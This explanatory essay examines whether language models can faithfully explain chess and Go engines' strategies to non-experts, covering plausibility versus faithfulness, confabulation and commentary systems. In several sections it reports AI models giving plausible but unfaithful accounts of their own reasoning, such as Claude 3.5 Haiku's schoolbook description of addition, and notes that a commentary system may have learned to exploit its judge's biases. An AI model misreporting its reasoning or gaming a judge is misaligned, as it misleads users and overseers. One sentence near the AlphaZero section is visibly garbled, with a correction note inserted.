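# Can one AI system faithfully explain another's strategy to non-experts?

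## The explainer, the agent and the audience

People can now ask one AI system to explain another. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, looks at what a second system has done and explains why to a human reader in ordinary words. The second system may be a chess or Go engine, a program that learned a task by trial and error, or another language model. This is appealing because many of the strongest systems output decisions without reasons. But a language model can write a convincing reason without having any information about the real one.

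*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chess. The move to explain is Black's queen to h4, with check. White's king has to move to g1, and Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2 with a second check, which opens the diagonal between the two queens. White must deal with the check, so Black can take the white queen. One language model called queen to h4 the strongest move, noted that the queen now targeted h2, and wrote of "a direct mating net against the exposed king". Its verdict was correct and its individual claims were defensible, but it never mentioned the capture on g2, which is the point of the move.

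Suppose a beginner sees an engine recommend this move, asks the language model why, and gets that answer. The beginner will probably believe it, because the engine was right, the prose is fluent and nothing in it is plainly false. But the beginner will then think Black is attacking the king, when Black is about to win the queen.

The explainer is the system that writes the explanation, and the agent is the system whose decisions it explains. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Its strategy is what it would do across all the situations that may arise. A chess agent's strategy, for example, includes what it would do if White's king stood on a different square. The audience here is a reader with no expertise in the agent's field. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the agent decides, but a reader can find an unfaithful explanation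 convincing.

### How the agents decide

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls chess engines "silent experts". Engines have followed the same basic plan since the mathematician Claude Shannon described it in 1950 (Press and Golubev, 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*). They search through possible continuations, evaluate the positions these lead to, and choose the move whose continuation comes out best. An evaluation is a number, usually given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the example below, a positive number favours the engine. The engine has two moves to choose from, and the opponent has two replies to each.

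| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Evaluation, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | Brings out a knight | +3.0 |
| Take a pawn | Gives check and wins a rook | −4.0 |
| Castle | Defends the centre | +0.5 |
| Castle | Attacks on the wing | +0.8 |

A competent opponent will pick whichever reply is worst for the engine. Taking the pawn is therefore worth the lower of its two numbers, and so is castling, and the engine takes the higher of the two results:

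max( min(+3.0, −4.0), min(+0.5, +0.8) ) = max(−4.0, +0.5) = +0.5

This rule is called minimax. The engine castles, and its principal variation, the sequence of best moves it calculates for both sides, is "castle, then the opponent defends the centre". A beginner would ask why the engine didn't take a free pawn. Taking it would lose a rook, but the principal variation doesn't show this because it includes only the best moves for each side.

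Real engines also skip work through alpha-beta pruning, the standard shortcut, which drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move the engine has already examined. If the engine looks at castling first and then finds the reply that scores −4.0, it can skip the knight reply. So an engine has often proved that a rejected move is inferior without calculating its exact score. The other difference from the toy tree is scale. The Stockfish project says version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

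Stockfish's notes on version 12, from 2020, describe two ways the program could score a position. The classical one computed the score from chess concepts that experts had written in by hand, so a programmer could look up how much each concept contributed. The newer one was a neural network that worked from basic inputs and had learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. The developers removed the handwritten method in 2024, according to the notes on version 16.1, and the current Stockfish 19 still relies on a network. The network has no list of concepts and their contributions, so an explainer has to get terms like "exposed king" or "weak pawn" from somewhere else.

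Go programs, and the chess programs that descend from them, add a network that suggests moves. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a "policy network" selected the next move to play and a "value network" predicted the winner. Its successor AlphaZero joined the two. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021)

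[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.]

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a single network that takes in the position as a list of numbers and has two outputs, a "policy head" for moves and a "value head" for the expected result. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes how AlphaZero uses these outputs to search by simulation. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree to its edge, guided by the network's outputs. The search then returns new move probabilities, which can differ from the network's original ones. AutoGo, a Go program, has a teaching display that separately shows the raw probabilities, the raw value and the value after search, and points users to moves where the two values differ. Explaining why such a program played a move may therefore require explaining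 why the search changed the network's initial assessment.

AlphaZero is also an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Unlike AlphaZero, many reinforcement-learning agents do not search when they act. For example, an agent in a maze might earn 1 point for reaching the exit and lose 0.01 for each step. A route of 20 steps scores 0.80 and a route of 30 steps scores 0.70, so training favours the shorter route. The reward shapes the policy, but the policy need not represent the goal of finding the exit. If the exit was in the upper right corner of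 every training maze, the agent may have learned to head for that corner rather than for the exit.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Bhaskar and colleagues use a small language model with 36 layers and 2,048 activations per token in each layer, or about 74,000 per token in total. They pair it with Leela, a chess network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares in each layer, or nearly a million per position. Leela plays at a near-superhuman level without search. When it plays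 this way, it produces no tree of possible moves for an explainer to cite, so any reasons for its moves are in those unlabelled activations.

### Four kinds of access

What an explainer can find out depends on what its builders let it see. At minimum, they can show it recorded behaviour, meaning the situations the agent met and what it did in them. In the basic condition of Hebbar and colleagues, the language model gets one board position and one move. It may still write useful chess commentary, but the commentary is about the position, and could be identical if a grandmaster had played the move or a child had played it by luck. A long record is better because it shows regularities. A thousand runs of the maze agent would establish that it goes to the upper right, but not whether it goes there for the exit or for the corner.

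The agent's own outputs, such as scores, move probabilities and principal variations, tie the explainer to this particular agent. Learners can already look at them directly. *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* colours the moves that the engine KataGo considered according to how many points each is likely to lose, and shows the principal variation behind any of them. Outputs show how the agent ranks moves and how it predicts play will continue but, as Press and Golubev point out, they do not supply the ideas. The famous example is AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, which measures how strange the move was but does not explain its purpose.

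An agent's outputs can also be wrong about the game. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% and then fell into a trap that a person would easily have seen. A faithful explanation of its play would have had to include that overconfident estimate, even though a helpful coach would have corrected it.

With query access, the explainer can change the situation and see what the agent does. If the maze agent still goes to the upper right after the exit is moved to the lower left, the corner was what mattered. For chess, Hebbar and colleagues give their language models tools that include trying out a variation and comparing two moves. Press and Golubev have Stockfish play on from its best move and from a weaker one, then look for features that appear only after the best move. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language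 agent* (2026), which pairs a language model with the engine Lc0, discusses "multi-step counterfactual querying", or chains of such what-if questions. Queries are a natural way to fill the gap in the toy tree, since the explainer can ask what happens after the pawn capture and learn about the lost rook. Queries show what a choice depends on, but two quite different computations can give the same answers to every question asked. Press and Golubev acknowledge that their own measure does not test whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

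Activations are the only one of these sources that lies inside the computation. An explainer that could read them might find out whether the maze agent represents the exit's position at all, and a researcher who could also overwrite them might see whether the route changes. But in an engine that searches, the network's activations cover one position at a time, and much of the decision comes from the search program comparing millions of positions. The activations also have to be translated into words, which is another step where a language model can make things up. Bhaskar and colleagues connect their language model to Leela's layers and first train the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on the g-file. That teaches the model to extract chess facts from Leela's activations, but not to report why Leela ranks one move above another.

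### A reader who cannot check

Strong players can make up for much of this. They can play through a bare variation and supply the ideas themselves, and Hebbar and colleagues observe that annotation for experts largely replaces prose with variations. Their own commentary task assumes a club player, because beginners lack the vocabulary of tactics and position. Beginners need prose, which is harder to test than a variation. Anyone with a board can play out "rook takes g2, check", but it is much less clear what would show that a move "increases the pressure".

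Numbers are not much easier. According to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026), the official broadcast from Geneva gives viewers winning-chance estimates, a move predictor and evaluation tracking, alongside grandmaster commentary. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has defined an evaluation of +1 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, though a viewer could reasonably take it to mean an extra pawn. The chess site Lichess uses a formula, reproduced by Hebbar and colleagues, that converts +1 (100 centipawns) into about 59%. That figure cannot be a plain chance of winning, because the formula gives a level position 50% even though many chess games are drawn. Both scales are valid, but a non-expert cannot tell which one is on the screen.

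Explanations for beginners also have to be short. Ten seconds of search at 500 million positions per second covers five billion positions, and a beginner may read a hundred words about them. An account that short leaves out almost everything, so it can mislead by selection alone, as the commentary on the queen move did. Some decisions do have a short and true explanation. Press and Golubev exclude forced mates from their test because the mating line already explains the move. Other decisions may rest on slight advantages spread over thousands of branches, and a language model will usually give a one-sentence reason for these too, even though no single reason exists.

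Even an amateur can sometimes catch an error, given the right material. In *LLM Chess Logic Hallucination*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user describes a language-model coach that had been given the engine's line but wrote that a queen's capture on f1 forced "an exchange of queens", although the piece on f1 was a rook. The user compared the sentence with the line and objected. The language model that received the objection agreed, and said the word "forcing" had probably led the coach to blend two separate events. Nothing in the report suggests that this model had looked at the coach's computation, so although the user could check the board to see which piece was captured, they had no way to check this account of why the coach got it wrong.

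## What makes an explanation faithful

The language model's account of the chess coach's mistake may have been true, but the only reason to believe it was that it sounded reasonable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper's example is a program that learns from explanations written by people and then writes explanations for another model's decisions. Its training favours text that resembles a human explanation, but doesn't compare that text with what the other model did. Roughly the same is true of most language-model explainers.

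Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

### Five properties

People also confuse faithfulness with correctness and with usefulness, and faithfulness itself comes in two kinds.

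| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the world | What the explanation states about the board, the road or the sum is true | Compare it with the facts |
| Plausible | People find it convincing | Ask them |
| Useful | People do their own task better with it | Measure their results with and without it |
| Behaviourally faithful | It correctly implies what the agent will do in related situations | Change the situation and watch the agent |
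| Mechanistically faithful | The reasons it names are causes at work in the agent's computation | Change the computation and watch the agent |

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, so a rise in people's scores doesn't prove that they have understood anything. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that a model supposedly relied on. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more sensible than the punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and their results improve. But the highlights are random and have nothing to do with how the model decided.

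Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They reject comparing explanations with correct answers too, because a faithful explanation has to include the agent's mistakes, such as KataGo's overconfident estimate. A grandmaster's notes can therefore show whether an explanation is correct about a chess position, but not whether it is faithful to the engine.

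The difference between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness is clearest in agents that write down their reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving models of this type in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* In one of their examples, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line permits crossing, and then it changes lanes. To check behavioural faithfulness, a researcher can edit the tree out of the image. If the tree is the real reason for the lane change, the car should then carry straight on. For mechanistic faithfulness, they require that the written reasoning control the car. If a researcher overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by bypassing the reasoning.

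Foutter and colleagues use "behavioural faithfulness" in a weaker sense than the one in the table, to mean that the image, the reasoning and the action are consistent with one another. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes checks for this consistency if the judge is perfect. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can write consistent reasoning and still compute its action by a pathway that bypasses the text.

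A separate explainer usually writes after the agent has acted, so its words cannot have caused the action. Its explanation can be faithful only if it describes what in the agent caused the action.

### Where the word "confabulation" comes from

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which resemble dreams, from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory.

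*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry has been married for 30 years, but when asked how long, he says four months. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry fills gaps in his memory with whatever seems likely given what he does know. He believes his answers and does not intend to deceive anyone.

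A listener who lacks the facts will usually not notice that an explanation is false. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

In AI, a confabulation is an invented account of an agent's reasons or internal state, presented as true. It differs from a hallucination, which is a false statement of fact inside an explanation, such as a reference to a piece that isn't on the board. As with the chess coach, a reader can catch a hallucination by checking the board, but not a confabulation.

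Researchers also use the word "confabulation" for healthy people's mistaken accounts of their own choices. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), although the paper does not use the word. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

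Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer questions about their reasons by judging which causes are plausible. A stocking's knit or weave is a plausible reason to prefer it, but its place on a table is not. On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they find it by the same kind of inference a well-informed stranger would make.

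The same article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced them. People who had not read the file guessed how much such details would influence someone.

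| Judgement | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

In every case, participants described their reasons much as outsiders did. Their reports were accurate only for intelligence, and there the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what outsiders can infer from a general description. The same standard suits AI explainers. If an explainer with access to the agent does no better than one given only the situation and the move, its accuracy is not evidence that it used that access.

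Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that people could be wrong about the causes and still observe the process correctly. This argument may defend the reliability of some human introspection, but it helps an AI explainer less, because mechanistic faithfulness, as defined above, is about causes.

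### Three hard cases

Many tests of faithfulness rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe it as an assumption researchers rely on, without judging whether it is sound. For the maze agent, a behavioural test can show which reasoning the agent uses, because an agent that heads for the exit and one that heads for the corner will go to different places once the exit is moved.

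Such a test cannot separate two chess programs that choose the same move in every possible position, one by searching and the other by looking the move up in an enormous table. The explanation "It declined the pawn because it saw that it would lose a rook" correctly implies what both programs will do, but it describes only how the searching program chose its move. Under the Model Assumption, a method that gave these programs different explanations would count as unfaithful, even though anyone who wants to know how they work needs different explanations. A reader who only wants to predict their moves can be wrong about how the table program works and still predict correctly, until someone modifies one of the programs, for example by cutting its search time in half.

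An explanation can name a real merit of a move and still be unfaithful, because the agent never computed that merit. A chess engine that looks three moves ahead and counts pieces might move a knight because the move wins a pawn. The same move also prevents a checkmate six moves away, which is too far ahead for the engine to find. An explainer that consults a stronger engine writes that the knight moved to stop the mate. This explanation is convincing, and a student may learn more from it than from the engine's actual reason, but it is wrong about why the engine chose the move. Removing only the pawn would probably change the engine's choice, while removing only the mating threat would not.

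So an explanation can be a confabulation even when everything it states about the board is true. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about memory. A patient who recounts an event that actually occurred is still confabulating if the apparent memory does not depend on the past experience in the way that a real memory does.

A network may place its knights in the centre because doing so won it more games in training. The advantages of a central knight then help to explain how the network acquired the habit, even if nothing in the network represents those advantages when it picks a move. The explanation "It plays this because central knights control more squares" could therefore be accurate about the training but false about how the network chose the move.

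Confabulation can persist even when the explainer and the agent are the same system. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

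When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's actual method to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add as training adjusted its internal circuits directly, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

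The schoolbook account is plausible and correct about arithmetic, and it would help a child. It also predicts the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right. But the two accounts predict different mistakes. Forgetting to carry can only cause an error in a sum that involves carrying, whereas a poor estimate could put the answer to 42 + 37, which involves none, off by ten. The schoolbook explanation also fails Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since anyone who went to school would have guessed "it carried the 1" without seeing the model.

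Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuits in a simplified substitute for the model and report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could have missed a carrying step. But they also intervened in the real model. In one text, the model had to complete a journal citation whose year was, in effect, the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit table is a cause of the model's answers.

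### Is "faithful enough to be useful" good enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg do not want researchers to demand perfect faithfulness. They ask for ways to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Their argument, filled in a little, goes like this:

1. An explanation that people can read is simpler than the agent's decision process, so it loses information.
2. An explanation that loses information will differ from the agent in some situations.
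3. Anyone who demands faithfulness in every situation must therefore reject every readable explanation, the good ones along with the bad.
4. People use an explanation for a particular purpose and in a limited range of situations.
5. Errors outside that range do not harm that purpose.
6. So an explanation need only be as faithful as its use requires.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) supports the second step mathematically. It treats an explanation as a function that imitates the agent, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. If the explanation is simpler than the agent, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

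This applies only to explanations that imply an action for every situation. "It declined this pawn because taking it would lose a rook" implies nothing about most other positions, so it can be entirely true but incomplete. The first three steps are therefore a stronger argument against perfect accounts of a whole strategy than of a single decision.

The fifth step is the weakest, because people don't always know in advance which situations they will meet. Suppose the maze agent heads for the corner, but an explainer has described it as heading for the exit. If the exit is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 test mazes, the explanation will be wrong about one maze in a thousand. If the agent's owner later puts exits elsewhere, the explanation will be wrong most of the time. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error. A limit on the worst error also limits the average,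 but an explanation with a low average error can still fail completely in a rare case.

People often want explanations because of rare cases. Foutter and colleagues argue that faithful reasoning matters most in unusual scenes, where a driving model has little data to go on. They trained a driving model by rewarding reasoning that fitted the scene and was consistent from step to step. On artificially edited images of unusual scenes, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model did. This is some evidence that sound reasoning accompanies sound behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but the training rewarded consistency, which a model can achieve without mechanistic faithfulness. They also tested an existing driving model on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often steered better even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.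 Good driving in ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

A defender can reply that an explanation should come with limits. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness separately for different tasks and input regions. Rao shows that an explanation of one region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole and still be accurate there. This is a good reply if the reader knows where the region ends. It is safe to tell the agent's owner, "It goes to the exit, but we have only tested mazes with the exit in the upper right." Without the second half, the owner can't know when to stop relying on the explanation.

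The strength of the argument depends on how the explanation is used. The argument seems right for a chess lesson, since a slightly wrong idea about an engine does the student little harm. It is much weaker for someone deciding whether to trust an agent under new conditions, because that person needs the explanation to be accurate about situations nobody has tested.

### The 2026 impossibility result

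Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turn the conflict between simplicity and faithfulness into a theorem that takes the agent's performance into account. They call it a quadrilemma, because an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions at once:

- **Complexity of the operation environment.** The true relation between inputs and outputs is complex.
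- **Goodness of the AI's performance.** The AI performs sufficiently well.
- **Interpretability of the AI's explanation.** Humans can interpret the explanation.
- **Complete faithfulness of the AI's explanation.** The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

An explanation of an AI is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every output the AI might give. An AI's own code and weights meet this condition, but faithfulness alone is not enough, because they can take a person years to read. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, comes to 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take 14 years. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, which is enough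 to prove an impossibility result without defining interpretability.

For a single input, the theorem is this inequality, with lengths in bits:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here x is the input and y is the right output. Q(y|x) is the probability the AI assigns to y, and L is the length of the explanation. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, known as Kolmogorov complexity. The constant c does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

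The proof uses an idea from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and then use a short code to identify the right output, y. The code takes about 1 bit if the AI gives y a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024. The explanation and the code together therefore work as a program that produces y. No program for y can be shorter than C(y|x), so if the AI is good and the code is short, the explanation must account for at least the rest of that length.

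Suppose the right answer to a question is a long text that takes at least 10,000 bits to specify, and the AI is good enough for a code of 1,000 bits to pick it out. The explanation then needs roughly 9,000 bits, ignoring the small terms. At 7 bits per English character, that is about 1,300 characters, which anyone can read in two minutes. So the inequality rules out readable explanations only where the right outputs are complex enough. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate this complexity in practice. They instead point out that computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write good text.

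The theorem is an awkward fit for chess and Go because a short program, minimax search to the end of the game, can find the best move in any position. It would take impossibly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. By this measure, perfect chess is a simple environment, so the inequality does not rule out a perfect player with a short and completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work. Rao's result is more relevant to a real engine because it concerns the agent as it stands, with all its learned weights, rather than the simplest possible agent for the task.

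The proof also applies to explanations of the AI's mechanism. Suzuki and Wang note that if the AI's internal values are added to its output, the same inequality limits explanations of those values.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. They do not measure how much faithfulness a short explanation must lose, leaving that question to later work. Their theorem is consistent with a loss of anything from one case in a million to most of the agent's behaviour. They also allow for a surrogate model, a simpler system that imitates the agent. A short explanation can be completely faithful to the surrogate, but in a complex environment the surrogate must then perform worse at the task. The inequality does not determine how often the surrogate will disagree with the original agent.

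Rao comes closer to an answer by defining, for any agent and any length of explanation, the smallest error that an explanation of that length can achieve. He proves that this error never rises as the permitted length grows. But his definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute. Researchers therefore can't use this definition to calculate how faithful the best hundred-word account of a given chess engine could be, and have to write such accounts and test them.

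## Commentary on chess and Go moves

Since at least 2018, researchers have been building programs that write comments on individual chess moves. Most are designed to explain why a move is good, which is a different task from explaining why an engine chose it.

### Justifying a move and explaining a choice

A justification gives reasons why a move is good, whoever played it, while an explanation of a choice gives the reasons that led a particular player or engine to the move. A strong engine can check a justification against the board, but it can't check an explanation this way because the explanation's accuracy depends on what went on in the player or engine that chose the move.

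The difference between explaining a move and justifying it is clearest when the move is bad. Suppose an engine that looks four moves ahead takes a pawn and, as a result, loses its queen on the fifth move. The engine took the pawn because its search counted the extra pawn but ended before the loss of the queen. Nobody can justify the capture, so a program that sets out to justify every move will have to make up a reason.

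What a program can say about an engine's move depends on its inputs. If it reads only the board and the move, it can justify the move but can't report why the engine chose it. If it also reads the engine's evaluations and variations, it can report some of the engine's reasons, such as the loss of the rook that led the engine to reject the free pawn in the earlier example. The engine's activations could supply more, provided someone shows that the features read from them affect the engine's choice.

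### From forum comments to engine verdicts

In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected more than 298,000 move-comment pairs from about 11,000 games on a chess forum and trained a neural network to write similar comments from features of the position. People rated its output about as correct and fluent as the forum users' own comments, although this comparison covered only direct descriptions of moves. The network learned from people's comments on people's moves, so it could describe or justify a move, but it was not explaining an engine's choice.

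In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019), Zang, Yu and Wan trained a neural chess engine and a text generator together. The generator drew on the engine's internal representations and predicted moves, which gave it unusually deep access to the engine. The resulting program could play a little chess, but the engine was there to help with the writing, and the text justified moves from human games.

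Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a stronger engine, Leela, in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*. They compared Leela's estimates of the probability of winning after the move played and after the best move available. The difference determined a tag for the move's quality, which guided a language model as it generated the commentary. When a move was tagged as a blunder, that judgement came from Leela's estimates, but the language model generated the reasons from what it had learned about how people usually criticise blunders.

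### Concept-guided commentary

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to get reasons out of the engine as well as a verdict. Their method works in four steps:

1. **Label positions.** Stockfish 8, an old version with handwritten concepts, scores 200,000 positions on each of 21 concepts, such as White's king safety or Black's passed pawns. For each concept, the researchers keep the 10,000 positions with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
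2. **Find the concept in Leela.** They run these positions through Leela and record the activations in the last layer before its outputs. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the high-scoring positions from the low-scoring ones. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept vector.
3. **Rank the concepts.** For the move under discussion, they measure how far each concept's score changes.
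4. **Write the comment.** GPT-4o, a general language model, receives the position, the move, the engine's evaluation and the top-ranked concepts. It also gets worked examples and a list of every attack on an opposing piece.

The third step is a short calculation. If v is the vector for a concept and a is the list of Leela's activations, then

change in concept = v · a(after the move) − v · a(before the move)

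where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In one example, Black's queen goes to d3, and the method picks out pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. GPT-4o then wrote that the move supports the advance of Black's passed pawn on c3. Without the concepts but with the engine's evaluation, it had predicted the reply "g2-g6", which is not a legal pawn move.

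The classifiers were about 91% accurate on average. They only had to distinguish very high scores from very low ones, so they would probably do worse on ordinary positions.

Five club players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves. In the table, correctness runs from 0 to 1, and the other columns show how often the judges found each kind of error.

| Commentator | Correctness | Illegal move or missing piece | Tactical error | Long-term error |
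|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 20% | 26% | 28% |

The concepts made the comments considerably more correct, and the judges also found these comments the most relevant and complete. Forum users' comments scored 0.62 for correctness and those of Jhamtani and colleagues' program 0.63, but the program's comments averaged nine words. For the queen move to d3, its comment was only that Black had moved his queen to a safe square. Surprisingly, the concepts did not reduce errors about long-term advantages, even though king safety, space and pawn structure are mostly long-term. The list of attacks may account for part of the other improvements, since Kim and colleagues included it to stop GPT-4o from mentioning pieces that were not there. They acknowledge that they did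 not test the comments on novices.

Although this method reads Leela's activations, its text is still a justification, because the moves came from games between forum users and Leela had not chosen them. The method also ranks concepts by how much they change, which does not show whether they are the reason a move is good. If a queen captures a rook and leaves its own king exposed, king safety may change more than anything else, but the move is good despite that change. Kim and colleagues also designed the prompt so that GPT-4o could ignore wrongly ranked concepts, which improves the commentary but weakens its connection to Leela. To show that a concept mattered to Leela, they would have had to alter it in the activations and see whether Leela's preferred move changed.

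### Fluent comments and false ones

Kim and colleagues also proposed GCC-Eval, an automatic judge in which a language model scores comments for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, using an engine's evaluation to help with the first two. Its scores agreed with the human judges' scores better than older measures did, but it has no separate score for correctness.

Hebbar and colleagues found that this omission matters. Their method splits a comment into small claims and checks the ones that chess software can decide. To check the claim that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, for example, the software looks up which squares the queen attacks. They ran both methods on 1,948 comments and found 451 in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. GCC-Eval gave a third of those 451 at least four out of five for relevance. When GPT-5.4 worked without chess tools, 97% of its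 mostly false comments got a high relevance score, the same share as for all its comments.

A judge of this kind is even riskier as a training target. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* rewarded its commentary system for high scores from a language-model judge, then used the same judge to evaluate it. A higher score could mean that the commentary improved or that the system learned to exploit the judge's biases.

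Hebbar and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4's rate of false claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2% when it could use Stockfish and software that looks up pieces and legal moves. The real rates may be higher, because their method misses some errors that human players catch. Without tools, the models were poor at telling mistakes from sound moves. On a scale where 100 means finding every bad move with no false alarms, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them. A learner who asks a language model without tools about a blunder may therefore get a confident argument for playing it.

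A factually accurate comment could still miss the right ideas. The researchers compared the comments with points that human annotators had made about the same moves. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% of these points with or without tools, and the best system covered 58%. Even a comment that covered every point would only justify the move, not explain why an AI system chose it, because the annotators were explaining the chess and the moves came mostly from human games.

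### What is true after one move and not after another

Press and Golubev use a method they call BinProp to look for features that appear after an engine's best move but not after a weaker one. They have a language model write small programs, each of which checks a position for one feature. They keep a program if its feature is more common in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely duplicate another feature. For instance, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of their winning positions and 5.5% of their losing ones.

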